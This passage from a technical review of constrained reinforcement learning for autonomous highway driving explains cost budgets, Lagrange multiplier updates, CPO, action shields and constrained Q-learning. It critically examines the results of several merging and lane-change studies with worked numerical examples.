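Training was repeated ten times from different random starts, and each policy was tested on 150 drives. With a cost limit of 0, the average cost of about 0.1 reported above means that the car spent 1.5 seconds per drive in a lane it was never supposed to enter.

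The experiment doesn't show how often the car crashed. Time in the oncoming lane is easy to understand, but three seconds there are harmless on an empty road, while one second in front of a lorry can be fatal. Neither a budget of 0.2 nor the composite limit can be converted into crashes per mile.

Learning is also less reliable in theory than ordinary Q-learning, where each update shrinks errors by the discount factor. Carrara and colleagues prove that their update can magnify errors without bound, because a tiny change in an action's estimated cost can decide whether it fits the budget, and so whether its whole reward is gained or lost. The algorithm did converge in their experiments, but they can only conjecture why.

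### Carrying the remaining budget forward

The simplest way to update a budget is to subtract what the car has already spent. With δ for the budget, c for the cost just incurred and γ for the discount factor, the remainder is

δ(next) = (δ − c)/γ.

If the budget is 0.50, the cost is 0.10 and γ is 0.95, the car has (0.50 − 0.10)/0.95 = 0.42 left. Dividing by γ is necessary because a cost at the next decision counts for only 95 per cent as much as the same cost now.

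Brahmanage and Kumar show that exact subtraction works if nothing happens by chance but can fail in random traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle can merge now at no immediate cost. Half the time, the driver behind makes room, and the lowest possible future cost is 0. Otherwise, she closes the gap, and the lowest possible future cost is 0.10. The lowest possible average cost of merging is therefore 0.05 (again ignoring discounting), which just fits a budget of 0.05.

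After the merge, exact subtraction leaves a budget of 0.05 in both cases. If the driver closed the gap, the car can't avoid a cost of 0.10 and exceeds its budget. If she made room, the budget allows the car to take some other risk with a cost of 0.05. If the car takes that risk, the average cost across the two cases is (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075, which exceeds the limit of 0.05.

Their solution is to give each next state the budget it needs, plus a share of anything left over:

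δ(next) = V*(next state) + (δ − Q*(s, a))/γ,

where Q*(s, a) is the lowest expected cost after taking action a in state s. In the example nothing is left over, so the car gets a budget of 0.10 if the driver closes the gap and 0 if she makes room, for an average of 0.05. At every decision, the policy may choose only actions whose Q* fits the current budget. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every such policy meets the original limit if the limit is achievable in the first place.

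The proof assumes exact values of V* and Q*, and the rule can exclude some policies that would meet the limit. In the random grid world, the rule earned only slightly less reward than the best possible policy, and the difference disappeared as the moves became more predictable. For the nine driving tasks, which were treated as deterministic, the rule used exact subtraction.

With the new update, a car that has just had bad luck gets a larger budget than one that has not. This is correct for an average limit, but passengers may find it odd that the car can take more risk when a drive is already going wrong. The budget still doesn't cap the cost of any single drive.

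*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a maximum cost for each action based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context.

The context matters because dividing the budget equally among the remaining decisions would bring back the conflict with progress. Suppose a merge has 24 decisions and a budget of 0.06, and moving over has an expected cost of 0.02. The budget covers three such moves, but an equal share is only 0.0025 per decision, so the car has to wait. If it incurs no cost in the meantime, its share reaches 0.02 when three decisions are left. It could then merge only in the last 1.5 seconds, when it has almost no ramp left.

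## Learning a policy under an average limit

In the three-policy example, an engineer can list each policy's reward and cost and calculate the multiplier that fits the limit. A learning program starts without that list, so it has to find a good policy and the right multiplier at the same time, and each depends on the other. The usual method adjusts the multiplier a little after each batch of driving, which is simple but slow to react.

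### One round of the loop

In the merging study by Li and colleagues, each round starts with driving. The car follows its current policy, and the program stores every decision with its reward, its cost and the state that followed. It then draws a random batch of stored decisions and uses it to update its estimates of future reward, Q, and future cost, Q_c. (It trains two networks for Q, because a single one tends to overestimate.)

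Next, the program shifts the policy towards actions with a high value of Q − λQ_c. With invented numbers for the car that could move left in front of the third driver, the choice depends on the multiplier as follows:

| Action | Future reward | Future cost | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 25 | Score at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 17 | 0.08 | **16.92** | **15** | 13 |
| Keep lane | 15 | 0.01 | 14.99 | 14.75 | **14.5** |

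Finally, the program compares its estimate of the expected total cost, Ĉ, with the limit d and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)}.

The learning rate α sets the step size. If the cost is above the limit, the multiplier rises and danger is penalized more heavily in the next round. If the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, but never below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the car for causing danger. The rule follows from the dual problem described earlier, in which the program looks for the multiplier that gives the lowest upper bound. The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is −(C − d), so adding α(C − d) moves the multiplier in the direction that lowers the Lagrangian.

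### Why the multiplier lags

Li and colleagues start the multiplier at 1.0 and use a learning rate of 0.0001. If the cost exceeds the limit by 0.1, the formula raises the multiplier by only 0.00001, so doubling it would take 100,000 updates. In the three-policy example, aggressive overtaking exceeds the limit by 0.05 and the multiplier has to reach 25, which would take 4.8 million updates at this rate. (The rewards in the two tasks have different scales, so merging may need a much smaller multiplier.)

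The program was probably faster in practice, because the study lists Adam as its optimiser. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so as long as the excess keeps the same sign, the multiplier moves by roughly 0.0001 per update and takes about 10,000 updates to double. The drawback is that a cost slightly above the limit raises the multiplier as fast as a cost far above it.

If the multiplier hardly changes during training, its starting value acts much like a hand-picked penalty weight. An engineer who updates the multiplier slowly should therefore check whether its final value differs when it starts at 0.1 or 10 instead of 1.

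Other parts of the loop also add delay. The policy network needs many updates to respond to a new multiplier, and the cost network needs more updates to learn the changed policy's cost. The stored decisions come from older policies and span a fifth of the training run, so an update may react to driving that the car no longer does.

### Swinging around the limit

A higher learning rate reduces the lag but can make the multiplier overshoot. Suppose the program in the three-policy example has a limit of 0.05, a learning rate of 100 and a starting multiplier of 0. While the car overtakes aggressively, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the multiplier rises by 5 per update. When the multiplier reaches 25, the car switches to keeping large gaps. Its cost is then 0.03 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 3 per update until it drops below 25 and the car switches back.

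| | Policy reacts at once | Policy reacts 10 updates late |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the multiplier after the first rise | 22 to 29 | 0 to 75 |
| Share of updates at a cost of 0.10 | 3 of 8 | 15 of 42 |
| Longest run above the limit after the first rise | 1 update | 15 updates |
| Average cost over a full cycle | 0.05 | 0.049 |

With a delay, the multiplier keeps rising for ten updates after it has reached the right value, and later keeps falling for ten updates after it should have stopped. A learning rate of 10 would keep the multiplier between about 22 and 30 even with the delay, but the car would spend its first 60 updates, instead of its first 15, at twice the permitted cost.

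Even without a delay, the program never settles on one policy. It uses aggressive overtaking in three of every eight updates, the same share as in the best mixture, so the average cost over training meets the limit. But the engineer usually keeps only one policy at the end, and its cost will be 0.10 or 0.02 depending on when she stops. She can measure several late versions and keep one that meets the limit, or keep all of them and have the car pick one at random for each trip, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

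Li and colleagues warn of such oscillations and give a convergence proof for their own updates. If each policy is within ε of the best one for its multiplier, the multiplier ends up within a distance proportional to √ε of an optimal value. However, ε is hard to measure for a neural network, and even the exact multiplier doesn't guarantee the right policy because of the ties described earlier.

### The merging study

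Li and colleagues trained every algorithm in highway-env with five random seeds and 500,000 decisions per run. The ego vehicle started 80 metres before the merge zone. They trained in medium traffic and tested on 400 drives at each of three traffic densities. A drive counted as successful if the vehicle reached the goal with a total cost below 0.5.

The basic algorithm is a version of soft actor-critic for a short list of actions. The second version adds a cost limit with a multiplier, and the third adds the action shield. The full method also estimates future reward and cost by summing the observed values over several steps before adding an estimate for the rest. With three steps, for example, the target is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃), where V(s₃) is the estimated value of the state after those steps. A collision then affects the estimates for earlier decisions sooner.

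The comparison methods were PPO, dueling DQN (a variant of Q-learning with neural networks) and a lattice planner, which generates many candidate paths and chooses among them without learning. These are the results in medium traffic:

| Method | Success | Collision rate | Average cost | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice planner | 99.0% | 0.010 | not reported | 10.12 s |
| Dueling DQN | 94.3% | 0.005 | 0.28 | 11.47 s |
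| PPO | 97.7% | 0.018 | 0.03 | 11.62 s |
| Basic algorithm | 97.5% | 0.008 | 0.25 | 11.33 s |
| With a cost limit | 97.3% | 0.005 | 0.13 | 11.54 s |
| With a cost limit and a shield | 98.8% | 0.008 | 0.02 | 11.58 s |
| Full method | 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 11.46 s |

The cost limit roughly halved the average cost and lengthened the merge by 0.2 seconds. The collision rates correspond to about three crashes without the limit and two with it, far too few to establish a difference. The limit helped more in dense traffic, where the success rate rose from 94.5 to 97.2 per cent. In light traffic, the basic algorithm already succeeded in 99.2 per cent of drives, and the limit added 0.1 percentage points.

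The shield then reduced the average cost from 0.13 to 0.02. Part of this reduction has little to do with danger, because the cost also includes "unexpected" decisions. Li and colleagues show a car without the shield steering to the right after it has merged, a command the shield blocks.

Their staged comparison leaves out the basic algorithm with a shield but no cost limit. This is a serious gap, because the shield may make the limit irrelevant. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the shield holds the average cost at 0.02. Because the cost is 0.08 below the limit, the plain rule lowers the multiplier from 1.0 to zero in 125,000 updates. After that, the program maximises reward alone, and only the shield keeps the cost low.

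PPO also kept its average cost low without a limit, although it crashed more often in medium traffic. In dense traffic, it succeeded slightly more often than the full method (99.5 versus 99.0 per cent), with a slightly lower cost and the same collision rate, but took half a second longer to merge. A low average cost in this task therefore does not require a multiplier, and the choice of learning algorithm affected the cost at least as much as the limit did.

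Li and colleagues write that more than 40 per cent of the costs for dueling DQN and the basic algorithm were above 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If these are costs per drive, at least 40 per cent of those drives should have counted as failures, but both methods succeeded in 87 per cent or more at every density. The learned policy also merged faster than a human driver, but this comparison is weak because it covered a single scenario and the person steered the simulated car with keyboard arrow keys.

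### Whether an average cost of 0.13 breaks the limit

The fuzzy-logic rule described earlier never sets a limit above 0.1. The policy with a cost limit but no shield averaged 0.13 in the traffic density it was trained for, so it appears to violate even the loosest limit, although the two numbers may measure different things.

The limit applies to the discounted total, while the reported average may be undiscounted. Li and colleagues don't give their discount factor, γ. A merge of 11.54 seconds contains about 23 decisions. If γ is 0.99 and all the costs fall within the merge, an undiscounted cost of 0.13 corresponds to a discounted cost between 0.103 and 0.13, which is still above 0.1. If γ is 0.95, the discounted cost could be as low as 0.04.

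The way the program estimates cost makes a larger difference. The CMDP limits the expected total cost from the start of a drive, but the multiplier update averages the cost network's estimates of remaining cost over stored decisions from all stages of a drive. Suppose every merge has 24 decisions and one cost of 0.2, at the twelfth decision. Ignoring discounting, the remaining cost is 0.2 for the first 12 decisions and 0 for the last 12, so the average is 0.1. By this estimate, the car meets a limit of 0.1, even though every merge has a cost of 0.2.

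The multiplier could therefore be working with a limit of 0.1 and still produce an average cost of 0.13, but the policy would not meet the limit as the CMDP defines it. Li and colleagues don't state which limit they used for these tests. If it was 0.01, the value that worked best in their separate comparison of limits, the policy clearly exceeded it without the shield, and the full method's 0.02 would also be above it. They could easily check whether the policy meets the limit by averaging the discounted cost over complete test drives and reporting it beside the limit.

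### Reacting to how fast the cost changes

The plain multiplier update responds only to the accumulated excess. Engineers who design thermostats and cruise control call this integral control, and they often add two more terms to it. The resulting proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule sets

λ = max{0, K_p e + K_i Σe + K_d Δe},

where e is the present excess Ĉ − d, Σe is the sum of all excesses so far and Δe is the change since the last update. The three gains K_p, K_i and K_d set how strongly each term counts.

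Suppose all three gains are 100, the limit is 0.05, the cost has been steady at 0.10 and the excesses add up to 0.20. The multiplier is then 5 + 20 + 0 = 25. If the cost now falls to 0.06, the terms become 1, 21 and −4, and the multiplier drops to 18. The integral term alone would have risen from 20 to 21. The PID rule lowers the multiplier while the cost is still slightly above the limit because the cost is falling fast, so it overshoots less. It is also more sensitive to noise. If chance moves the estimated cost by 0.05 from one batch of drives to the next, the derivative term moves the multiplier by 5.

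Xu and colleagues used a PID rule in their 2024 lane-change study. As printed, the rule adds all three terms to the previous multiplier, which accumulates the excess twice. With their gains of 0.000002, 0.0000002 and 0.0000001, a constant excess of 1 would bring the multiplier to about 10 after 10,000 updates, compared with 0.002 under the formula above. Accumulating twice tends to worsen overshoot. Their code may differ from the printed rule.

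Their settings also include a tolerance of 0 for constraint violations. If this means a cost limit of 0, the excess can never be negative, so with these gains the printed rule can never lower the multiplier. In that case the multiplier can't oscillate, and the extra terms can't be damping an oscillation.

They trained for 400,000 steps of 0.1 seconds in SUMO, with 15 vehicles per kilometre. The cost was 1 for each step in which the time to collision with the vehicle ahead or behind was below 2.7 seconds. (The printed formula has the fraction upside down, presumably by mistake.) The comparison policy used the same algorithm without a cost limit. Both policies drove 400 test episodes at each density:

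| Vehicles per km | Collisions, with limit | Collisions, without | Speed, with limit | Speed, without | Lane changes, with limit | Lane changes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 14.51 m/s | 14.06 m/s | 82 | 78 |
| 15 | 0% | 1% | 14.36 m/s | 14.04 m/s | 137 | 146 |
| 18 | 0.75% | 2.5% | 14.17 m/s | 13.98 m/s | 226 | 164 |

At the training density, the rates of 0 and 1 per cent correspond to no collisions for the constrained policy and four for the other, a split that chance would produce fairly often. Over all three densities, the constrained policy had 3 collisions and the other had 14. If the two policies were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 80 times. The constrained policy was therefore probably safer, but Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and training another pair of policies might have given a different result.

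The two versions also learned from different signals. The unconstrained version lost 200 points for a collision, while the constrained version had no collision penalty and received the time-to-collision cost instead. At every step with a gap below 25 metres, both lost one point for each missing metre. The unconstrained policy therefore lost as many points for staying 15 metres behind another car for two seconds as it did for crashing. This makes 200 points a poor collision penalty, and a better one might have narrowed the difference between the two versions.

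At 15 vehicles per kilometre, the constrained policy had no collisions, so a collision penalty would not have changed its average reward of 0.005. It therefore did better than the unconstrained policy, which averaged −0.102, on the reward the unconstrained policy was trained on. Since a cost limit can't raise the best available reward, the unconstrained training must have missed a better policy. The cost signal seems to have helped the program learn, which is useful but separate from balancing speed against safety.

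### Solving a small constrained problem at each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) avoids the lag differently. It calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the last one. It treats reward and cost as straight lines near the present policy and looks for the change x in the network's parameters that will

maximise g·x subject to ĉ + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and ĉ is how far the current cost exceeds the limit. The last condition defines a trust region, which keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for the linear approximations to be useful. H measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects the car's choices, and δ limits how much one update can change them.

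To illustrate the possible cases, suppose a policy has a single setting for assertiveness. Raising the setting by 0.1 always increases the reward and adds 0.02 to the cost. One update can change the setting by at most 0.1, and the cost limit is 0.05.

| Present cost | Change in the setting | Predicted cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.10 | 0.04 | every permitted change meets the limit |
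| 0.04 | +0.05 | 0.05 | a full step would exceed the limit |
| 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.05 | the smallest reduction that meets the limit |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.08 | no permitted change meets the limit |

In the last case, the program ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. These updates don't depend on an accumulated excess, so the setting doesn't keep falling after the cost has come back under the limit. The new policy can still exceed the limit if the true cost rises faster than the straight-line prediction or the estimate of the present cost is too low.

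Standard CPO also discards its driving data after each update, because the slopes describe only the policy that produced the data. *Towards Robust Decision-Making for Autonomous Highway Driving Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps old drives and reweights them. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.4, the recorded action counts double. Training can then still use rare situations that the car no longer encounters.

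The researchers trained this version, standard CPO and another learning algorithm, DDPG, on a three-lane road in CARLA, where the other cars had a target speed of 25 m/s, varying by up to 5 m/s either way. The version with stored data approached its final reward after about 1,500 rounds of training, while standard CPO began to improve rapidly only after about 2,300. Both had reached a low cost by round 2,500. In testing, they averaged 27.5 and 27.3 m/s respectively, compared with 24.8 m/s for a rule-based controller that uses the same two driver models as the overtaking study.

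The zero-collision claim applies to the version with stored data. Comparing that version with DDPG reveals little about the effect of cost limits, because DDPG crashed or left the road in every test. The researchers had copied DDPG's settings from a simpler task and suggest that this may explain its poor reward. The fair comparison is with standard CPO, which used the same reward, cost and settings. That comparison supports reusing old data, but it can't show the effect of a cost limit because both methods have one.

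The reward in this study also subtracts the whole cost. With a multiplier λ, CPO therefore maximises R − (1 + λ)C, where R is the reward for speed, comfort and finishing, and C is the cost. Even when λ is zero, the cost has a penalty weight of 1. The cost includes a term for driving below the minimum speed, so a car that slows down to avoid a dangerous gap can use up part of its safety limit.

### A separate multiplier for each state

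With a single multiplier, low costs in most states can offset high costs in a few. Suppose a car spends equal time on an empty road, where its expected future cost is 0, and in dense traffic, where it is 0.08. The average of 0.04 meets a limit of 0.05, so the multiplier falls, even though the expected cost exceeds the limit whenever the car is in traffic.

In their 2023 study with the safety index, Fischer and colleagues train a network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state. The program maximises the average of v(s) − λ(s)v_c(s), where v is the expected future reward and v_c measures expected future cost relative to the limit. In the example, the multiplier falls to zero on the empty road and keeps rising in dense traffic until the cost there is 0.05 or less. This replaces the limit on the average with a stricter limit that applies in every state the car visits.

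The multiplier that the network outputs for a state also indicates where the car stands relative to the limit. It is zero if the car is safely within the limit, and positive but finite if the car is right at it. If no policy can meet the limit from that state, the multiplier grows without bound, and Fischer and colleagues treat it as infinite once it passes a threshold. With a single multiplier for all states, one such state could increase the weight on cost everywhere and make the car overly cautious on an empty road.

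The tests used a three-lane road in highway-env, where the car aimed for 25 m/s in the right-hand lane and the other vehicles never changed lanes. Each drive lasted up to 400 steps and ended early if the car crashed or left the road. The model predictive controller looks for the best path close to an initial guess, so it can miss a better path in another lane. In the combined method, the learned policy supplies that guess.

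| Method | Failures, light traffic | Steps per drive | Failures, dense traffic | Steps per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 62.5% | 244 | 78.8% | 139 |
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 348 | 54.0% | 274 |
| Combined | 21.5% | 357 | 35.3% | 305 |

The combined method was also faster than the learned policy alone, by about 1.5 m/s in light traffic and 2 m/s in dense traffic. The learned policy and the controller evidently make different mistakes. Fischer and colleagues did not train a version with a single multiplier, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the separate multipliers contributed.

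### Predicting the steps to a violation

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, give the policy more information without changing the constrained algorithms. They train a network to predict how many steps remain until the next violation. After each drive, the program works backwards from any crash or road exit and labels each earlier state with the number of steps that remained. If the crash came at step 30, the state at step 10 gets the label 20. The network outputs a probability for each range of steps, and the policy receives these probabilities along with the ordinary state.

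This addresses the scarcity of collisions described earlier, because with a horizon of 20 steps, a single crash also gives a useful label to 20 earlier states. The labels depend on the driving policy, so the network has to keep learning as the policy changes.

They tested five constrained algorithms with and without the prediction, using recorded traffic from Waymo and from nuPlan's Boston data. The MetaDrive simulator replayed the scenes, with other vehicles reacting to the ego vehicle. Each data set supplied 5,000 scenes for training and 1,000 for testing. The cost is 2 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road. The arrows show the change when the policy receives the prediction.

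| Algorithm | Cost, Waymo | Success, Waymo | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian (plain multiplier) | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID (PID multiplier) | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

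On the Waymo scenes, the prediction lowered the cost for four algorithms, each by a statistically significant amount. On nuPlan, it lowered the cost for three and more than doubled it for the other two. Only P3O improved on both cost and success in both data sets. Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the benefit depends on the algorithm and the data.

The results without the prediction also allow a rough comparison of the multiplier rules, although the algorithms differ in more than how they enforce the limit. The PID version had the lowest cost on Waymo, but it also reached its destination least often. On nuPlan, the plain multiplier had a lower cost than either the PID version or CPO. These results give no reason to expect one remedy to work best everywhere.

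Most of the scenes are also unlike a highway. The Waymo training scenes contain an average of 12 pedestrians each, and many include intersections. The recorded human drivers had average costs of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan, and even the best learned policies had costs several times as high.

### Whether separating the cost made the difference

All these studies use a separate safety cost, but most also keep some safety terms in the reward, and none of their main comparisons isolates the effect of separating the cost from the reward.

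| Study | Safety still in the reward | Comparison without a cost limit | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | a constant safety term | same algorithm and reward | the cost signal is new |
| Xu and colleagues | a penalty for short gaps | same algorithm | collision penalty removed, cost signal new |
| *Towards Robust Decision-Making for Autonomous Highway Driving Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning* | the entire cost | DDPG and a rule-based controller | algorithm, settings and, for DDPG, the reward |
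| Fischer and colleagues | none | same algorithm and reward | the cost signal is new |
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | only a penalty for not arriving | none among the five algorithms | not applicable |

The first and fourth rows are the cleanest comparisons because the reward stays the same, but in both, the constrained program receives information that the other does not. For example, Fischer and colleagues' unconstrained policy learns about danger only because a crash ends the drive and stops the reward. Its higher failure rate shows that a safety signal helps, but an engineer could have supplied the same signal as a penalty in the reward.

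A direct test would subtract the same cost from the reward at several fixed weights, train a policy at each weight, and compare the constrained policy with the fixed-weight policy that has the same average cost. According to the theory described earlier, a weight equal to the final multiplier should give nearly the same trade-off. The closest existing test is by Carrara and colleagues, who found that one policy with an adjustable limit nearly matched ten with fixed weights. This suggests that the main benefit of the constrained approach is that it makes a suitable policy easier to find.

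That gain can still be large. To find the weight for one cost level, the merging study would need 50 training runs of 500,000 decisions each if it tried ten weights with five seeds per weight, while a working multiplier would need only five runs. This reduction depends on the multiplier bringing the cost to the limit, so researchers should report the multiplier's final value and the measured discounted cost for every seed.

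## Limits enforced at every decision

Even if training brings the expected cost exactly to its limit, some drives will go far over it. An engineer who finds those drives unacceptable can instead limit how often a drive's cost is too high, the average cost of the worst drives, or what the car may do at any single decision.

### Four kinds of limit on the same trips

Suppose four policies each drive the same 100 trips. Each decision at which the ego vehicle is closer than the safe distance to the car ahead adds 1 to the trip's cost, with no discounting. Trips not mentioned in the table have a cost of 0.

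| Policy | Trips with a cost | Average at most 0.2 | At most 5% of trips above 2 | Worst 5% average at most 3 | No decision too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 trips at 1 | 0.20, passes | 0%, passes | 1, passes | fails |
| B | 2 trips at 10 | 0.20, passes | 2%, passes | 4, fails | fails |
| C | 6 trips at 3 | 0.18, passes | 6%, fails | 3, passes | fails |
| D | 40 trips at 1 | 0.40, fails | 0%, passes | 1, passes | fails |

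A CMDP uses the average limit. This limit treats A and B alike, although A is briefly too close on every fifth trip and B stays too close for ten decisions on two trips.

A limit on the probability of violation depends only on how many trips exceed a threshold, not by how much. B would still pass if its two bad trips had a cost of 1,000 each. Conditional value at risk accounts for the size of the cost by averaging it over the worst share of trips, here the worst five of 100. But the other 95 trips contribute nothing to the estimate, so a program needs far more driving to learn from it. Li and colleagues suggest using conditional value at risk to reduce collisions further in their merging task, but they did not test it.

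If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, these three limits are equivalent, and an engineer can convert any one into the others. A policy that crashes in 1 per cent of drives has an average cost of 0.01, a 1 per cent chance of any cost, and an average cost of 0.2 over its worst 5 per cent of drives. The choice between the limits matters only when the cost varies in size, as it does when it measures lost safety margin.

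A limit on every decision is stricter than the other limits if it allows no cost at all, as in the last column, but it may not be if its threshold is above zero. Suppose the rule permits any action whose predicted chance of a collision is at most 1 per cent. A merge has 24 decisions, so a car that used the full allowance each time would crash in 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21 per cent, of merges. If it made ten decisions per second instead of two, it would crash in 70 per cent of merges.

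### Filtering actions inside the learning update

Constrained Q-learning, which Kalweit and colleagues published in 2020, enforces its rules at every decision. For each rule k, the engineer defines a cost c_k and a threshold β_k. The safe action set in a state contains the actions that satisfy all the rules:

S(s) = { a : c_k(s, a) ≤ β_k for every k }.

In the opening example, moving right would take the ego vehicle off the road. If the safety check also rejects moving left in front of the third driver, the set contains only "keep lane".

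The simplest way to use this set is to train with ordinary Q-learning, then have the car take the highest-valued action in the set. Kalweit and colleagues show with a small counterexample that this can give a poor policy. The car first chooses between two routes. The lower route earns 2. The upper route leads to a second decision, where one action earns 3 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other earns 1. No other step brings a reward.

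On a road, the upper route might be pulling out to overtake a lorry when the only gap ahead of the lorry is too short. The car can then squeeze into that gap or fall back behind the lorry.

| Method | Value of upper route | Value of lower route | What the car does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3 | 2 | takes the upper route through the unsafe state | 3 |
| Filter after learning | 3 | 2 | takes the upper route, finds the best action blocked | 1 |
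| Filter during learning | 1 | 2 | takes the lower route | 2 |

With the filter added only after learning, the value of the upper route still includes the 3 that the car can never collect. Constrained Q-learning removes it by restricting the maximum in the update to safe actions:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ in S(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ].

Suppose the upper route starts with a value of 3, the learning rate α is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The best safe action at the second decision is worth 1, so the first update gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. After seven updates the value is 1.96, and the car switches to the lower route.

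Enforcing a limit on the immediate cost at every decision turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP in which some states have fewer actions. Solving it requires no Lagrange multiplier, and the best policy need not be random.

Kalweit and colleagues then added more branches that offered a high reward but led through an unsafe state. They compared their method, constrained Q-learning, with Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering such a state. Their method needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. Much of this advantage comes from prior knowledge, because the filter already contains the list of unsafe states, whereas the penalised program learns each penalty only by entering the state.

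### Two lane changes in ten seconds

A filter on the immediate cost can't express a limit on the number of lane changes over the next ten seconds. For that, Kalweit and colleagues train the network to predict a total over a fixed number of decisions. Let j be 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise. The prediction for one decision is J₁ = j, and each longer prediction builds on the one before it:

J_h(s, a) = j + J_(h−1)(s′, a′),

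where a′ is the safe action that the policy would choose next. With two seconds between decisions, J₅ covers ten seconds. Suppose that after moving left now, the car would make 1.3 further lane changes on average in the remaining four decisions. Then J₅ = 2.3, which is above the limit of 2, and the filter removes the action. If staying in the lane leads to 1.6 lane changes, it remains available.

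The total covers only five decisions, so it can't grow without bound. It therefore needs no discounting, and the engineer can read it as a count. It is still an average, though, so a prediction of 2 could mean one lane change half the time and three the other half.

The prediction also assumes that the car keeps following its present policy. Suppose the limit is one lane change and the present policy never makes any. At each of the next two decisions, a lane change would bring the predicted count to 1, so the filter permits both. If the program adds both to the policy, the car will change lanes twice and break the limit. The next round of predictions would reveal this.

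Kalweit and colleagues prove that an exact version of their method converges to the best deterministic policy. However, their proof relies on checking each new policy against predictions made under the old one, and this example shows that the check is not enough.

### Fast with many violations, or slow with few

In SUMO, Kalweit and colleagues combined this comfort limit with the keep-right rule described earlier and a safety check on lane changes. To predict the outcome of a lane change, the check uses a planner that assumes constant speeds. When the rules conflict, safety takes priority.

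They compared their method with three others:

- ordinary Q-learning with the filter applied only while driving
- a reward with penalties for lane changes and for driving in the left lanes
- a penalty in the training loss for each forbidden action

The loss penalty pulls the value of a forbidden action towards zero. If the action would otherwise be worth 20, a penalty weight of w lowers its value to 20/(1 + w), which is 19.8 for a weight of 0.01 and 10 for a weight of 1. Kalweit and colleagues present this as the Lagrangian approach, but the weights stay fixed during training, so the experiment doesn't test a multiplier that adjusts to meet a limit.

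For each of the two penalty methods, they tried 50 random combinations of weights. Every combination gave either a fast car with many violations or a slow car with few. They then picked the combination with the fewest violations that still changed lanes, and trained each method ten times. In tests with 20 to 80 vehicles, Constrained Q-learning drove close to the desired speed without violating any rule. The penalty methods' results varied widely between training runs.

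The policy with the filter applied only while driving did worst and never left its starting lane. Perhaps ordinary training produced a policy that selected lane changes so often that the predicted count was always above 2, so the filter blocked every one.

These violations concern only comfort and keeping right. The safety check was also active for the penalty methods, so none of the cars made a lane change that it rejected. The experiment shows a filter enforces traffic rules more reliably than hand-picked weights do, but it does not show that the filter prevents more crashes. Part of the gap may also exist because the reward penalty doesn't match the keep-right rule, as described earlier.

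Kalweit and colleagues also trained a policy on the highD recordings of German drivers and tested it in SUMO. With 20 to 40 vehicles, it did as well as the policy trained in simulation. With 50 or more, it did clearly worse, but still better than the simulation-trained policy that used the filter only while driving. The recordings therefore contain enough information to learn a usable policy without trial and error, although the test took place in a simulator.

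These results date from 2020. Later highway systems check more than lane changes, using predictions of the ego vehicle's path, safe distances in two lanes or whole simulated futures. The 2025 merging study and the June 2026 system both filter the actions the car carries out, but their published learning updates don't include the filter.

### The shield in the merging study

The action shield that Li and colleagues built acts between the policy and the car's controls. The policy proposes one of its five commands, and the model predictive controller calculates where the ego vehicle would be half a second later. The shield then compares this position with the other cars, which it assumes will hold their speed. It intervenes in three situations:

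| Proposed command | Condition | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | the ego vehicle would enter the stretch of road that another car is about to cover | slow down |
| Move right | the ego vehicle has already merged | hold speed |
| Speed up or hold speed | the ego vehicle would stay level with a car in the target lane | slow down |

In the opening example, this check would let the ego vehicle pull out, even though the gap to the third car is 9 metres shorter than the safe-distance formula requires. The third car is 40 metres behind, travelling at 33 m/s. If the shield looks one second ahead, that car moves from 40 to 7 metres behind the ego vehicle's present position. The ego vehicle, at 30 m/s, will be 15 metres ahead of that position in half a second, so the shield detects no conflict.

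The shield also doesn't check the replacement. Slowing down is safe if the road behind is clear, but another car may be following closely.

Li and colleagues prove that replacing an unsafe action lowers the expected future cost, but they assume that the replacement has a lower cost than the original at the present step and at every later one. The lower total follows directly from that assumption. They don't prove that the assumption holds, which is what matters to a passenger. In their tests, the shield lowered the average cost without clearly changing the number of collisions.

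The update in this study does not fix the problem in the counterexample. The program stores the replacement action with its reward and cost, so it learns from what the car did. But when it estimates the value of the next state, it averages over the commands that the policy would propose, including those that the shield would replace. A route can therefore receive a high estimated value because of a command the car will never carry out.

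### Eleven networks and a table of permitted actions

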